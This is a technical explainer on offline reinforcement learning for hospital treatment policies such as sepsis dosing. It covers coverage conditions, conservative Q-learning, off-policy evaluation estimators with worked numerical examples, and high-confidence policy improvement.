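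| True chance of success | Share of intermediate states that are reachable | Successes in the records | Third outcomes in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The learner has to work out which intermediate states are reachable, which requires seeing the same states repeatedly. If 48 measurements are each divided into two ranges, there are 2^48 states. The cube root of that number is about 65,000, which a large hospital database could supply. With ten ranges each, the cube root is 10^16.

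Hospital records come from actual treatment, so they cannot contain states that no treatment leads to. Foster and colleagues prove a second, weaker theorem for such data. Under this theorem, the number of samples needed is at least the smallest of three quantities, one of which is 2^(C/32), or only 1,024 when C = 320. They also describe an earlier example by Amortila and colleagues, with even coverage of the features but only two states, in which infinite data would not identify the best policy.

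All of these problems are artificial, and none of the theorems implies that sepsis treatment is as hard. But the theorems do rule out a general guarantee based only on a good network and varied records. A hospital that wants a guarantee has to justify a stronger assumption about its own patients.

### Covering one good policy instead of all of them

Researchers can weaken the coverage condition by making the method pessimistic. Suppose 1,000 patients received dose A and 80% survived, while four received dose B and all survived. An ordinary method would select B. A pessimistic method compares the lower ends of the confidence intervals. At 95% confidence, A's survival rate is at least about 78% and B's at least 47%, so it selects A.

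The chosen dose has the highest lower limit, and if the intervals are valid, its true value is at least that limit. The loss compared with the best dose is therefore at most the gap between the best dose's true value and its lower limit. This bound does not depend on the uncertainty about any other dose.

For sequential decisions, Jiang and Xie describe a method that retains every Q-function that is consistent with the records. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. Its bound has nearly the same form as before, but C is now the coefficient of a single comparison policy. If that policy has a coefficient of 10 and the worst-covered policy has one of 10,000, the requirement in the worked example falls from 32 billion transitions to 32 million, ignoring a slightly larger log term. The comparison policy need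 not be the best one, so if the records cover only a fairly good policy, the method can still compete with that.

The theorem assumes that the class contains the Q-function of every policy under consideration and is Bellman complete for the comparison policy. Q-learning instead works with the best policy's Q-function. For this case, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that it is not enough for the class to contain the correct Q-function and be Bellman complete, even when the data cover the best policy well.

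In medical terms, the example is a choice between two first treatments whose immediate benefits differ by a small amount Δ. The slightly better one leads to a condition that the standard follow-up treatment cures. The other leads to a condition that the standard follow-up doesn't help. One of two untried drugs works for that condition, and the other does serious harm. A doctor who knows the right drug can do equally well from either condition, so the Q-function doesn't distinguish them. The learner can narrow the possibilities to four Q-functions and still not know which first treatment is safe. Guessing loses about half a point on average, however small Δ is. To reduce the expected loss to ε, the learner needs at least on the order of 1/(εΔ²) samples if there are enough states. For ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 samples when Δ = 0.01 and 10 million when Δ = 0.001.

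Liu and colleagues also identify extra conditions that make learning possible. One is a clear gap between the best and second-best action in every state, which seems unlikely for neighbouring doses of the same drug. Another is a penalty for departing from a reference policy. With this penalty, the required data grows only as 1/ε², but the guarantee is for the return minus the penalty. *A Tutorial* (2025) lists as an open question whether it is enough for learning that the class contains every policy's Q-function and that the records come from an actual policy and cover one good policy. The author suspects it is.

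### Conservative Q-learning

Keeping track of every Q-function consistent with the records is impractical for a deep network. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a simpler method that adds a penalty to the usual training objective. For each recorded state s and action a, a common version minimizes

α × [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ × ( Q(s, a) − target )²

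The sum runs over all actions a′, and its logarithm is a smooth approximation of the highest Q-value. The penalty is therefore large when some action has a much higher estimate than the one the doctor took. α controls the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the doctor gave the first of three doses, and the network estimates the three at 10, 10 and 14. The smooth maximum is about 14.04, so the penalty is 4.04α. Training lowers the third dose's estimate with a gradient of 0.96α and the second's with 0.02α, and raises that of the first dose, the recorded one, with 0.98α. If other doctors often gave the third dose to similar patients with good results, the squared-error term counteracts the penalty's effect on its estimate. If nobody gave the third dose, no term counteracts the penalty, and the estimate falls.

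When the estimates are stored in a table and the penalty targets a fixed policy, each update's penalty lowers the estimate for an action by exactly α × (p/b − 1), where p is the policy's probability of taking the action and b is the doctors'. For a policy that always gives one dose, the reduction is α if doctors gave that dose half the time, 9α if they gave it 10% of the time and 99α if they gave it 1% of the time. The penalty adds α to the estimate for any dose the policy never gives. Individual estimates can therefore be too high, but Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, then with high probability the policy's overall estimated value is no higher than its true value in every recorded state.

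In experiments, the method's policies earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods on many benchmark tasks. However, too large an α makes the estimates needlessly low and keeps the policy close to what the doctors already did. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this problem by using several recorded steps in each target instead of one. They prove that the resulting policy performs close to the best possible and at least as well as the behaviour policy, and they report better results than single-step methods on a standard set of simulated tasks.

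### Why pessimism does not certify safety

Kumar and colleagues' lower limit requires α to exceed a threshold that depends on unknown properties of the rewards and of how patients respond. For simplicity, their proof also assumes that the records contain every action in every recorded state. With 48 continuous measurements, nearly every recorded state occurs only once, so the records include only one of the 25 possible doses for that state. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear functions and to a simplified theory of neural networks, but a hospital would still have to choose α without knowing the threshold.

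The limit also holds only in recorded states, and Kumar and colleagues warn that a policy may lead to different states once it is in use. A series of doses that each look ordinary could leave a patient with both fluid overload and low blood pressure, a combination that was rare among the doctors' patients.

Even a valid lower bound on a policy's average return can be below the value of current practice, and it does not limit how often the policy causes a rare harm.

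Some forms of pessimism can even favour the riskier choice. Liu and colleagues give an example with two treatments and two Q-functions that both fit the records:

| | Treatment x | Treatment y |
|---|---|---|
| First Q-function | 1 | 0 |
| Second Q-function | 0.49 | 0.51 |

In a simple example, one Q-function gives treatment x a value of 1 and treatment y a value of 0, while a second gives x 0.49 and y 0.51. One kind of pessimism uses the Q-function whose best treatment has the lowest value. This is the second Q-function, so it chooses y, and the patient loses a full point if the first is correct. The other kind compares each treatment's lowest value under the two Q-functions, which is 0.49 for x and 0 for y. It chooses x and loses at most 0.02. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier methods based on the best policy's Q-function often use the first kind.

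### Unknown coverage and untested settings

A hospital usually cannot calculate C. It can count how often its doctors gave the recommended dose to the patients in its records, but C also depends on which states the new policy would lead patients into, and therefore on how they would respond to doses they did not receive. Where the policy goes beyond the records, the hospital has no data from which to estimate the ratio. The method that keeps all consistent Q-functions does not require C, and its lower limit is valid as long as the class contains the policy's correct Q-function. The hospital cannot confirm that from its records. If coverage is poor, the limit may also be too low to be useful.

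The developer also has to choose the network's size, the number of training rounds and α. In ordinary prediction, developers try several settings and keep the one with the smallest error on held-out cases. But held-out records don't contain the correct Q-values, and the score based on squared differences can favour a wrong function, as in the example with states A, B and C. The developer could estimate each finished policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation, but that method also has settings to choose.

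Jiang and Xie describe a partial solution for choosing between two candidate Q-functions when one is correct. Their method rounds both functions' values and groups all states and actions that have the same pair of rounded values. If values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, there are about 400 groups, however many states the problem has. Fitted Q-learning does not diverge when it gives each group a single value, so the developer can use the groups to test the candidates. A tournament of these pairwise comparisons extends the method to many candidates.

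This requires the records to cover the policy in the grouped problem as well as the real one, and coverage in the grouped problem is harder to interpret or check. In Foster and colleagues' example, every intermediate state has the same pair of values, so the method groups reachable and unreachable states together. In the grouped problem, the second action then leads to the third outcome with probability 3/8, but the records contain no rewards for that outcome.

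## Estimating a new policy's results from past records

A hospital that cannot check a theorem's conditions might hope to test the finished policy directly. Developers usually judge prediction programs this way. They set some patients aside during training, run the program on them and count its mistakes. With n such patients, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|measured error rate − true error rate| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

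For 20,000 patients and 95% confidence, the margin is just under one percentage point. Jiang and Xie stress how useful this simple bound is in ordinary machine learning. It holds for any fixed program, no matter how large its network is or how badly it was trained.

A new treatment policy is hard to test on past patients' records because the records lack the outcomes of doses that the doctors did not give. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the new policy's value from these records, even though they were made under a different policy.

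### Importance sampling

Suppose doctors gave drug A to 80 of 100 similar patients and drug B to the other 20, and a new policy would give B to everyone. Importance sampling gives each A patient a weight of zero and each B patient a weight of 5, so that the 20 B patients represent all 100. If 15 of those 20 survived, the estimated survival rate under the new policy is 5 × 15/100, or 75%.

For a series of decisions, the weight is a product with one factor per step:

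w = [ π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁) ] × [ π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂) ] × … × [ π(a_H|s_H) / b(a_H|s_H) ]

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w × G

Here π(a|s) is the new policy's probability of taking action a in state s, b(a|s) is the doctors' probability, H is the number of steps and G is a patient's return. The weight is the probability of the whole course of treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the doctors. Both probabilities depend on how the patient responds to each dose, but those factors are identical and cancel, so the method needs no model of how patients respond. Averaged over many possible datasets, its estimate equals the new policy's true expected return.

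This depends on three assumptions. In each state, doctors must sometimes take any action that the new policy would take. The recorded state must include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. The analyst must also know b. Researchers set b in a randomized trial, but an analyst using hospital records has to estimate it, for example by training a classifier to predict the doctors' choices. The classifier's errors multiply across steps, so if its probabilities are 10% too high at each of 20 steps, the weight is too small by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7.

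### Twenty patients out of 20,000

Suppose that at each step doctors choose between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy always selects one of them. Each factor in the weight is then 2 if the doctor's action matches the policy's and 0 if it doesn't. After 10 steps, a patient's weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if every action matched and 0 otherwise. About one patient in 1,024 has a non-zero weight, so a database of 20,000 patients contains about 20 whose treatment matches the policy.

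More generally, if no factor exceeds C, the weight can reach C^H. Jiang and Xie show that the error of importance sampling is at most about

V_max × √( (C^H / n) × log(1/δ) )

where V_max is the largest possible return. The number of patients needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to C^H, which is exponential in the horizon.

Doctors and policies often agree more than half the time. If they agree with probability 0.8 at each of 20 steps, about 1.2% of patients (0.8²⁰) match at every step, or 230 of the 20,000. The table shows how quickly the data shrink. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for the survival rate among matching patients, assuming 80% of them survive.

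| Chance of agreement per step | Steps | Matching patients | Weight of each | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 7,170 | 2.8 | ±0.9 points |
| 0.8 | 20 | 230 | 87 | ±5 points |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 1,024 | ±18 points |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.02 | 1.05 million | no estimate |

A new treatment policy that lowered mortality by two or three percentage points would be valuable, but the margin of error is small enough to detect that change only in the first row, where the policy nearly always does what the doctors did.

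Real records can also leave few patients for evaluating a new policy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned a sepsis policy and tested it on 3,855 held-out patients. On average, only 25 of them had a non-zero weight. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 did. The 25 matching patients also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives doctor and policy fewer chances to disagree.

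The analyst partly chooses the number of decisions. A 72-hour sepsis record contains 18 decisions with four-hour steps and 72 with one-hour steps. Sun compared several step sizes in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* and got the best and most stable results with one-hour and two-hour steps, using a static estimate of the doctors' policy. Shorter steps add factors to the weight, but doctors who seldom change a dose from hour to hour will also agree with a steady policy at a larger share of the steps.

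### The weighted form

Plain importance sampling can give impossible estimates. In the 10-step example, suppose 26 patients happen to match and 21 of them survive. The estimated survival rate is then 1,024 × 21/20,000, or 108%. In the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, the return had to lie between −100 and +100, but the unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of by the number of patients:

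estimate = Σ w × G / Σ w

This gives 21/26, or 81%. The result always lies between the lowest and highest returns in the data, and it varies much less from one dataset to another, but it is biased in small samples. With a single patient, the weight cancels out and the estimate is just that patient's outcome under the doctors. The bias disappears as the number of patients who carry weight grows.

An estimate can be wrong even when it falls within a believable range. Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted estimator to compare several sepsis policies, and the best appeared to be one that never gave fluids or vasopressors. Only patients who had received neither treatment matched this policy throughout, and they were at lower risk from the start.

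Analysts often soften a policy so that every patient has a non-zero weight, though most of the weights are still close to zero. The softened policy takes the recommended action with probability 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among the other actions. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tang and Wiens give 0.01 as a typical ε. With 25 doses, each of the 24 that aren't recommended has a probability of about 0.0004. If doctors gave the recommended dose and another dose equally often, a patient who received the other dose at just one step has about 1/2,400 of the weight of a patient whose doses all matched the policy.

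### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the reweighted ones:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If five patients have weights 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the weights sum to 10 and their squares sum to 40, so the effective sample size is 10²/40 = 2.5. It would be 5 if all the weights were equal and 1 if only one were above zero.

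Gottesman and colleagues use "effective sample size" more loosely, to mean the number of patients with non-zero weight. The two definitions agree when all the non-zero weights are equal, as in the coin-toss example. They can differ enormously for a softened policy, so readers should check which one a paper uses. A low effective sample size can rule out importance sampling altogether, as in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment where it was 0.21% of the sample.

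An estimate can be poor even when the effective sample size is high. Suppose doctors gave drug B to one patient in 10,000 and a new policy would give it to half of all patients. A sample of 1,000 patients will probably contain nobody who received B. In that case, every patient has the same weight, about 0.5, so the effective sample size is the full 1,000 even though the sample contains no information about B. The analyst can detect the problem from the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is about 0.5 here. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight, so the final result doesn't show this discrepancy and the analyst has to check the weights themselves.

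### Fitted Q-evaluation

Importance sampling discards much useful data. Jiang and Xie give the example of a system with one state and two actions. A modest number of records is enough to learn each action's average reward, and so the value of any policy, but importance sampling would still need exponentially many.

Fitted Q-evaluation works with single transitions. It begins with any estimate Q₀ and repeats the following regression, where π(s′) is the action that the policy under test would take in the next state:

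Q_k(s, a) = best fit to r + γ × Q_(k−1)(s′, π(s′))

The policy's estimated value is the average of the final Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' starting states. The method differs from fitted Q-learning only in its target, which uses the policy's next action instead of the action with the highest estimate. This avoids the upward bias described earlier.

In the 10-step example, 20,000 patients supply 200,000 transitions, and in half of them the doctor took the action that the policy recommends. Fitted Q-evaluation can use those 100,000 transitions, whereas importance sampling uses only 20 patients. Fitted Q-evaluation joins pieces of different patients' records, which is valid only if the state contains everything relevant about the past. If the state leaves out how much fluid a patient has already received, the method may attach the good result of one patient's second litre to another patient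 who has already had five.

The regression also needs the Bellman completeness and good coverage discussed earlier. Unlike importance sampling, it gives no clear sign when there is too little data to support an estimate, because the network produces a number for every dose, including doses that no doctor gave. Evaluators therefore need another way to detect where data are lacking.

Some studies skip this step and report the Q-values that the learning method itself produced. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* compared these Q-values with estimates from fitted Q-evaluation in about 450 runs and found that the Q-values were 5 to 131 times as high.

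### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts with a fitted model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct the model's mistakes. For one decision, it is the average over patients of

V̂(s) + w × [ r − Q̂(s, a) ]

where Q̂ is the fitted Q-function and V̂(s) is the value it predicts for the new policy in state s.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 patients received drug B, and 15 of those 20 survived. If the model predicts 90% survival on B, that would mean 18 survivors among the 20, three too many, so the weighted correction is 5 × (15 − 18)/100 = −0.15. The estimate is 0.90 − 0.15 = 75%. If the model predicted 70% instead, the weights would correct that error too, giving 0.70 + 0.05 = 75%.

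Now suppose the model correctly predicts 75%, but the analyst has misjudged the doctors' habits and uses a weight of 3 instead of 5. Plain importance sampling would give 3 × 15/100 = 45%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 75%, because the model's errors average zero, and multiplying them by the wrong weight still gives zero. With enough data, the doubly robust estimator is correct if either the weights or the model is correct.

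*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the idea to a series of decisions by adding a correction at every step:

V̂(s₁) + Σ_t γ^(t−1) × w_t × [ r_t + γ V̂(s_(t+1)) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

Here w_t is the product of the factors up to step t, and the value after the last step is zero. These products still grow exponentially, so in long treatments the corrections can be noisier than the errors they are meant to fix. Normalizing the weights reduces the noise but adds some bias.

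In practice the estimated weights and the fitted outcomes may both be wrong, often for the same reason. If the records omit something that doctors could see, such as how ill a patient looked, both are distorted. Gottesman and colleagues found that the weighted doubly robust estimator made their learned policy look better than the doctors. A weighted estimator without a model did not show this advantage, and Gottesman and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the model's overly favorable predictions.

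### Confidence intervals

The safest interval uses only the range of possible values. In the 10-step example, a patient's weighted return lies between 0 and 1,024. Multiplying the formula used for prediction errors by this range gives a margin of ±9.8 for a survival rate that must lie between 0 and 1. Jiang and Xie's bound, which uses the fact that most weights are zero, gives about ±0.39 if a constant factor is left out. Such intervals are valid at any sample size when the doctors' probabilities are known, but they are usually too wide to support a decision.

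Most studies use narrower intervals. One method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the spread of the weighted returns. Another, the bootstrap, draws a new sample of patients at random from the records, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the estimate. After perhaps 1,000 such samples, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. The bootstrap should sample whole patients rather than individual decisions, because successive decisions for one patient are not independent.

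Both methods infer uncertainty from the spread in the sample, which can be misleading when the estimate depends mostly on a few rare patients. With 2,000 patients in the 10-step example, there is a 14% chance that nobody matches. Plain importance sampling then gives an estimate of zero with a margin of zero. If three patients match and all survive, the weighted estimate is 100%, both in the full sample and in every bootstrap sample that contains any of the three. The interval then has zero width, although three survivors out of three are compatible with a true survival rate of 30%.

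A confidence interval may leave out the uncertainty that fitted models add. In *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*, von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023) did not retrain their models for each bootstrap sample because it would have taken too much computing, and they call the resulting intervals overly narrow. They also advise fitting the models on one part of the data and calculating the estimate on another, then swapping the parts so that no data are wasted.

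Choosing a policy for its high estimate also tends to favor policies whose estimates are too high by chance. If a developer compares 96 equally good policies and the errors in their estimates are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one policy's 95% interval lies entirely above its true value. Errors from a shared dataset are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but the bias remains. The developer can avoid it by computing the chosen policy's interval from the records of patients who were not used in the selection.

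Intervals of this kind do not include the error from a wrong assumption. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) estimated the total SOFA score, where lower is better, under two simple sepsis policies. It used two estimators, one that was doubly robust and one that allowed for actions the records do not show.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Estimate allowing for hidden actions (95% interval) |
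|---|---|---|
| Always give intravenous fluid | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) |
| Never give it | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |

The doubly robust intervals overlap almost completely, so a doctor could not tell from them which policy is better. The other intervals are far apart and suggest that giving fluid is better. Each interval is correct only if its assumptions hold, and the widths of the intervals do not show which ones to trust.

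### How well the estimators rank policies

A developer who wants to pick the best of several policies needs a correct ranking more than correct values. Tang and Wiens tested how well policies can be ranked on a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate every policy's true value. The simulated patients have four vital signs and may have diabetes. At each step the policy can use any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, which gives eight actions. The return is +1 for survival and −1 for death.

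The researchers trained 96 networks on 10,000 simulated patients treated at random, varying the network size, learning rate and number of training rounds. They then ranked the 96 resulting policies using 10,000 more patients and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the average correlation between the estimated and true rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

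| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulation in a model learned from the records | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.64 |
| Q-values from training | below 0.3 |

The doubly robust estimator did worse than both of the methods it combines, despite its theoretical advantage. The policy it ranked first was sometimes more than 0.5 worse than the best one, and a gap of 0.5 is equivalent to about 25 percentage points of survival. All the methods did better at producing a shortlist, and their top five nearly always included a policy close to the best. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest narrowing the list to, for instance, 24 policies with weighted importance sampling, which takes little computation, and then choosing among those with fitted Q-evaluation. This worked about as well as applying fitted Q-evaluation to all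 96, except with very small samples of around 500 patients.

These conditions are favourable because treating patients at random gives excellent coverage, and the simulator has no missing measurements or hidden influences on treatment. Selection became slightly worse when the simulated doctors followed a nearly optimal policy with little randomness. Some of the 96 networks had only one round of training, which may also have made it easier to tell good policies from bad ones than it would be among serious candidates.

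An estimator can also rank policies well without estimating their values accurately. The learned simulation model gave almost every policy a score near zero but still achieved a correlation of 0.66. An estimator that added 0.3 to every learned policy's true value would rank them perfectly, but would make many of them look better than the doctors when they are not.

### Checks in recent studies

*Position* (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data. The algorithms' apparent performance varied considerably with the evaluation metric and how the researchers set up the decision problem, and a random policy sometimes outperformed them. Recent studies have responded by reporting several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling, the weighted doubly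 robust estimator and a learned simulation. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which treats simulated sepsis patients, argues that neither reweighting nor simulation is sufficient alone, but that agreement between them is stronger evidence than either.

Agreement can be weaker evidence than it looks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* reported that a deep Q-network beat the clinicians on all three of its estimators:

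| Estimator | Learned policy | Clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

The clinicians' value should be the same in every row, because it is the average return of their own patients and needs no off-policy evaluation. Since it differs, either the estimators scored the return differently, or at least one is wrong by several points, which is many times the improvement that the study reports. The three estimators also use the same records and definition of the state, so an omission in either would affect all three in the same direction. In another 2026 study, *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, estimates from weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation varied substantially, and the intervals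 for different policies overlapped.

Doctors may find a death rate easier to judge than a return. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a deep Q-network on records from more than 11,000 intensive-care patients to set calories, protein and fluid for tube feeding. They used the relationship between returns and deaths in the records to convert the policy's estimated value into a "calibrated mortality" of 18.8%, compared with 22.8% under the clinicians. This conversion cannot correct an estimated value that is too high. Their reward puts survival and death 30 points apart, so an overestimate of 1.2 points would account for the whole difference in mortality, ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards along the way.

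Translating a policy's estimated value into patient outcomes can also expose an implausible estimate. Gottesman and colleagues assigned a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps. The doctors' mortality of 21% corresponds to a value of about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would score about 50 if stays were the same length. Using a learned simulation model, the researchers estimated their own policy's value at 70. To reach that, the policy would have had to save every patient and also cut the average stay to about half.

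Researchers can also test how a policy behaves without estimating its value. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) audited two sepsis models for reliance on patterns in doctors' past actions. On MIMIC-IV, a database not used for training, one model had a sensitivity of 0.10 and the other 0.01. Such an audit can reveal a policy that copies doctors for the wrong reasons, but it does not show how many patients would survive under that policy.

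### Distinctions that a dataset has lost

Public datasets often combine or summarize measurements. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) worked out when this makes it impossible to determine a policy's value, even with unlimited records and full knowledge of how the original decisions were made.

Suppose half the patients have high lactate and half have low lactate, but the released records omit lactate. Doctors gave a vasopressor to half of each group. Survival was 70% both with and without the drug. A new policy would give the drug only to patients with high lactate. If the drug helps those patients and harms the others, survival under the policy could be as high as 100%. If the effects are reversed, it could be as low as 40%. Both cases produce the same records, so records from more patients would not narrow the range.

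For a single decision, Lee and colleagues prove that the dataset is sufficient exactly when all the patients it merges have the same importance weight for each action. In the example, a treated patient should have a weight of 2 with high lactate and 0 with low lactate, so the dataset must not merge the two. If the policy instead treats everybody, both patients have a weight of 2, and the same dataset is enough to evaluate it. A dataset may also be enough to compare two policies even when it is not enough to evaluate either one.

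The data's owner can use this result to repair a release. Lee and colleagues labeled each released record with one of at most 64 categories, chosen to separate patients or users with different weights. In 24 tasks based on video recommendations, the labels reduced the range of possible values by a median of 93%. The owner has to know in advance which policies people will want to evaluate, and the theorem does not yet cover a series of decisions.

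Analysts can lose distinctions when they simplify the state. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a sepsis policy, then repeated the clustering from four other random starting points. The new policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

### Policies that order tests

If the records contain the correct diagnoses, they can be used to measure the accuracy of a program that diagnoses patients from the tests they had. A program that also chooses the tests is harder to evaluate, because it may choose one that the doctor never ordered. The records don't contain that test's result, so there is no way to tell what diagnosis the program would have made.

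Von Kleist and colleagues use the example of a patient with chest pain. The doctor orders a troponin blood test and then a coronary angiogram, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, before deciding whether the patient is having a heart attack. The total cost combines the price and harm of the tests with the cost of a wrong diagnosis. The task is to estimate this cost for a program that would have ordered different tests.

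Two assumptions determine which methods can work:

- No unobserved confounding means that doctors chose tests using only information in the records. The estimators described above then apply, with tests in place of treatments.
- No direct effect means that a test does not change the patient's condition. The unrecorded results then existed all along, and the analyst can treat them as missing data.

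If neither holds, the records cannot determine the program's performance. A blood test hardly affects the patient, but an angiogram can cause bleeding or infection.

When both conditions hold, a record of testing can provide more information than a record of treatment. If a patient had two tests, the analyst can hide one result to see what would have happened with only the other test. Von Kleist and colleagues therefore use each patient's record to simulate every sequence with the same tests or fewer, and reweight the results to correct for the sequences they cannot simulate.

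Including patients who had extra tests can greatly increase the number of usable records. Suppose there are ten possible tests, doctors ordered each one for a random half of 20,000 patients, and a program always orders the same two. Only about 20 patients had exactly those two tests, but about 5,000 had at least those two and can be used. If the program always orders all ten, only about 20 patients are usable by either method. Von Kleist and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with artificial data. Their method needed far fewer patients for a program that ordered each test half the time, but had no advantage for one that ordered every test.

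They also tested shortcuts that earlier studies had used. One runs the program on each record but blocks any test whose result is missing, so it evaluates a program that orders fewer tests than the real one would. Another fills in the average result, which hides the abnormal values the test is supposed to find. A third keeps only patients who had every test, who may be sicker than the rest. All three gave clearly wrong answers even when the assumptions held. A doubly robust version of the new method stayed close to the truth when either of its two fitted models was wrong.

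When the tests did affect the simulated patients, only standard off-policy importance sampling remained roughly correct. That method requires the order of the tests. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023), a companion paper, reports that some studies have applied offline reinforcement learning to datasets that do not record this order, which cannot be done validly.

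All of these methods assume that every patient has a correct diagnosis on file. If doctors confirm some heart attacks only by angiogram, a patient who never had an angiogram may have the wrong diagnosis on file, and a program that correctly orders the test for that patient would appear to make a mistake.

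## Methods that accept a policy only when it provably beats current practice

A cautious hospital would adopt a new policy only if the lower confidence limit on the policy's value were at least as high as the value of current practice. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a learning method around this rule. The user sets a minimum value, usually that of the present policy, and a permitted error probability δ. The method returns either a new policy or the message "no solution found". It returns a policy below the minimum with probability at most δ, but it does not limit the probability of missing a better one.

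### Searching on one part of the records and testing on the other

The method has four steps:

1. Set aside one fifth of the records for the search and four fifths for the test.
2. Use the search records to choose a single candidate. The search estimates each policy's value and predicts its lower limit in the coming test, then picks the policy with the highest value among those likely to pass.
3. Reweight the test records by importance sampling and calculate the candidate's lower limit, once.
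4. Return the candidate if the limit reaches the minimum. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The split matters because a developer who searches and tests on the same records is likely to find a policy that passes by luck, as in the earlier example with 96 policies.

When records are scarce, the search tends to pick a candidate that scores very well on the records used for the search but then fails the test. To reduce this problem, Thomas and colleagues mix the candidate with the present policy. If doctors now give a dose with probability 0.4 and the two policies are mixed equally, the new probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.7. In Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task, an improvement took 400 trial runs instead of 900 when they chose the mixture by cross-validation.

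### How many patients a three-point improvement takes

Let X be a test patient's return multiplied by the importance weight, with any value above a cutoff c reduced to c. Returns run from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true value is at least

mean of X − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s × √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n )

where n is the number of test patients and s is the standard deviation of X. The cutoff can only lower the estimate, so the limit stays valid.

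Suppose 80% of patients survive under current practice and 83% would survive under a new policy that names one dose in each state. The table shows how many test patients it takes to shrink the margin to three points, with δ at 5% and c equal to the largest weight. The last column uses a t-test, which assumes the average of X is roughly normally distributed.

| Chance of agreement per step | Steps | Patients, bound above | Patients, t-test |
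|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 15,000 | 4,900 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 630,000 | 210,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 million | 2.6 million |

The search records add another quarter to each figure. Even then, the method would miss the improvement about half the time, because about half of all samples give an estimate below 83%. With the t-test, detecting the improvement 80% of the time requires about 2.3 times as many patients.

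Thomas and colleagues call methods that rely on the t-test or the bootstrap "semi-safe" because these methods make reasonable but false assumptions. In their experiments, the bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50 trial runs. All versions wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of Mountain Car trials, although the permitted error rate was 5%.

The value of current practice is also uncertain. Thomas and colleagues used an estimate of it as their minimum, and *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) likewise compares a candidate's lower limit with a plain estimate for the current policy. If that estimate is too low by chance, a slightly worse policy can pass. Comparing the candidate's lower limit with an upper limit for current practice would avoid this but would require still more data.

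### Repeated updates

A developer can repeat the procedure, collecting new data under each accepted policy. Data from a better policy makes it easier to verify further improvements. With 200 trial runs in Mountain Car, a single search reached about 60% of the best possible return, while repeated updates reached between 70% and 86%.

The error probabilities add up over repeated updates, however. The 2015 paper bounded the chance of at least one error at 2δ for any number of rounds, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ for k rounds. If a hospital updates its policy every month with δ at 5%, the bound for the year is 60%. To lower the yearly bound to 5%, the hospital would have to set δ at about 0.4% per update, which raises the number of patients needed for each test by two thirds.

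### Letting the user define the harm

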